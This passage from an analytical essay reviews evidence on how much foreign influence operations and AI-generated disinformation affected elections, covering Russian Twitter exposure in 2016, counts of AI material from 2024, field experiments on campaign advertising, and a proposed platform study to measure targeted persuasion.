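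One likely reason is that the IRA's posts were a small part of what people saw. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's timeline contained about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Exposure was also very uneven. The typical user had no Russian posts in a given week, while 1% of users, about 15 people in this sample, accounted for 70% of the exposure, and the top 10% accounted for 98%.

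The study also provides evidence, rare in this field, of who received an operation's messages. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents did. Most of the posts reached people through retweets by ordinary accounts they followed. The posts went to the right people if the operators mainly wanted to energise Donald Trump's supporters, but mostly to the wrong people if they wanted to win over his opponents or discourage them from voting.

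Eady and colleagues estimate that at least 32 million American Twitter users could have seen Russian posts in the eight months before the 2016 US election. The official totals for Facebook and Twitter are hard to compare because Facebook's 126 million counts people over two years, while Twitter's 288 million counts views over two and a half months.

The study found no effect, but it could have missed a small one. Of its 1,496 users, 1,042 had at least one post from a foreign influence campaign in their timelines. A simple comparison of how they and the other 454 voted could reliably detect only a difference of about 8 percentage points or more. Surveying the same people repeatedly makes the comparison more sensitive, but an effect of one point would probably still have gone unnoticed. The study is good evidence against a large effect on ordinary users, but it provides little evidence about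 the most heavily exposed users, because it included only about 15 of them.

Exposure was not random either, and strong Republicans had little room to move further towards Trump. A post in a timeline is only a possible exposure, since the user may have scrolled past it. The study covers only Twitter, so it does not test the effect of the Facebook and Instagram pages the IRA used to address Black Americans.

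### The elections of 2024

Many people predicted that generative AI would disrupt the elections of 2024. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, reviewed what investigators found afterwards:

| Place | What investigators examined | AI-generated material |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
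| Bangladesh | Claims that fact-checkers examined | 1.9% (deepfakes) |
| United States | Misinformation that the News Literacy Project tracked | About 6% |
| Meta's platforms worldwide | Misinformation that fact-checkers identified | Under 1% |
| United Kingdom | Viral deepfakes and AI disinformation | 16 cases |
| EU and French elections | Viral deepfakes and AI disinformation | 11 cases |

Older methods, such as real pictures with false captions, were much more common than AI-based ones. American intelligence agencies reported in September 2024 that AI was improving and speeding up parts of foreign influence operations but had not revolutionised them. Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtler ones.

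The counts are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they seem. They include only material that someone recognised as AI-generated, and a fake video of a politician is much easier to recognise than a paragraph of ordinary text. Williams and colleagues found that readers often mistake AI text for human writing, so tailored posts could have been common without appearing in any of these figures. The counts also measure output rather than audience size, and a single clip can have more viewers than a thousand others.

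In a well-known example, a fake recording of a pro-European candidate seeming to discuss electoral fraud went viral two days before Slovakia's 2023 election. A pro-Russian candidate won. Simon and Altay consider distrust of institutions and existing pro-Russian feeling likelier causes than the recording. That is plausible, but neither explanation can be tested directly because we can't observe the same election without the recording.

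They also argue that if AI had swayed voters in large numbers, polls or voters' behaviour would show traces of it. This is a fair reply to predictions of catastrophe, but it does not apply to an effect as small as 0.024 points.

The best evidence that influence operations have little effect comes from experiments on real political campaigns. A review of 40 field experiments in American general elections found that canvassing and advertising had an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. Another experiment showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with only small effects on turnout. Researchers also removed political adverts from some Facebook and Instagram users' feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, and detected no effect on knowledge, polarisation, turnout or views of the candidates. Since hundreds of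 adverts had so little effect, a few covert posts are unlikely to have much more.

Still, people can recognise an advert as an advert, but they may mistake a covert account for a neighbour. The two advertising experiments also involved no conversation, which was considerably more persuasive than a fixed message in the British experiments. However, canvassers do talk to voters, and the review found no average effect from canvassing either. In 2024, most American campaign teams used AI only for routine work such as drafting emails. The evidence is a good test of the predictions people made about that year, but a weaker guide to the agent-run campaigns that investigators found in 2026.

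### Small groups and changes of subject

A tiny average effect nationally can hide a larger local one. Suppose the country of 10 million has 200 constituencies of 50,000 voters each, and the operator reaches every voter in four of them and nobody elsewhere. The message still reaches 2% of the electorate and sways 2,400 people, but now there are 600 in each of the four constituencies. If they all switch from one leading candidate to the other, the gap between the two changes by 1,200 votes in each constituency, enough to decide a close seat. This is the strongest theoretical case for targeting by district, but it requires almost perfect delivery, which no documented operation has come near achieving.

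Reactions can also cancel out. If half the readers move 3 points towards a position and half move 3 points away, the average effect is zero, yet an operation meant to divide the public has succeeded. Eady and colleagues partly addressed this by looking at polarisation as well as average attitudes.

Checking every subgroup is rarely practical. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found that a short article or video clip can affect people's opinions for up to a week. They also concluded that an experiment would need an unrealistic number of participants to detect the accumulated effect of several such items, and even more to detect it within subgroups. Both sceptics and alarmists can cite this lack of evidence. The results of the campaign that showed people 754 adverts suggest that repetition adds little, at least for open advertising.

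Some operators may be trying to change what people talk about rather than their opinions. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) says that Russian operations now mostly do this. It introduces a Clemson University study that followed invented stories about President Zelensky from social media into Google searches. A Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 spread the stories.

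Searches are a better sign of attention than views, because a person has to notice a story before looking it up. The comparison is also easier when the story is invented, because hardly anyone would search for a purchase that Zelensky never made unless the story had reached them. But people who search for a story may be checking whether it is false, so the method measures attention, not belief. A story that people discuss and reject may still do damage, depending on what other discussion it displaced, which is harder to measure.

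### A study that would settle more

Researchers would need a platform's cooperation to find out whether targeting works outside a laboratory, because only the platform has records of which posts it showed to whom and can randomly vary what users see. The experiment that removed political adverts from Facebook and Instagram shows that such studies are possible.

The main comparison would have three groups: one would see messages tailored to their traits, another the best general message from earlier tests, and the third something unrelated. Many people in every group would never open the app at the right moment, which would dilute the results just as unexposed voters did in the population example. The platform can avoid this by recording when it would have shown the message to someone in the third group, then comparing those people with those who saw it.

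The groups would have to be very large. Detecting the half-point advantage in the bus-lane example already took about 39,000 people per group. If only 40% of that advantage is left after a month, detecting what remains would take about 245,000 per group. The experiment with 754 adverts was larger than this, but it measured turnout, which American voter files record for everyone. Measuring attitudes requires a survey, and most people do not answer surveys.

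To measure uplift, researchers could give two teams the same budget, deadline and audience, but give only one team a language model. They could compare how much each team produced, how many people it reached and how far its messages changed those people's views. The team with the model might produce ten times as many posts but persuade the same number of people.

The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit showed why researchers should not run covert campaigns themselves. They could instead show openly labelled messages to people who have agreed to take part, but the results might not apply to messages whose source is hidden. A platform that finds a real network could partly solve this problem. If its investigators plan to leave the accounts up for a few days while they trace the rest, the platform could hide the posts from a random half of users during that time. The other half would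 see only what they would have seen anyway, although the platform would have to justify showing them posts it knew were propaganda.

Even this would cover only posts that a platform ranks and displays. In private conversations like those of the exiled Iranian network, the operator chooses each target for a reason, so there is no comparable group of people who missed the message by chance.
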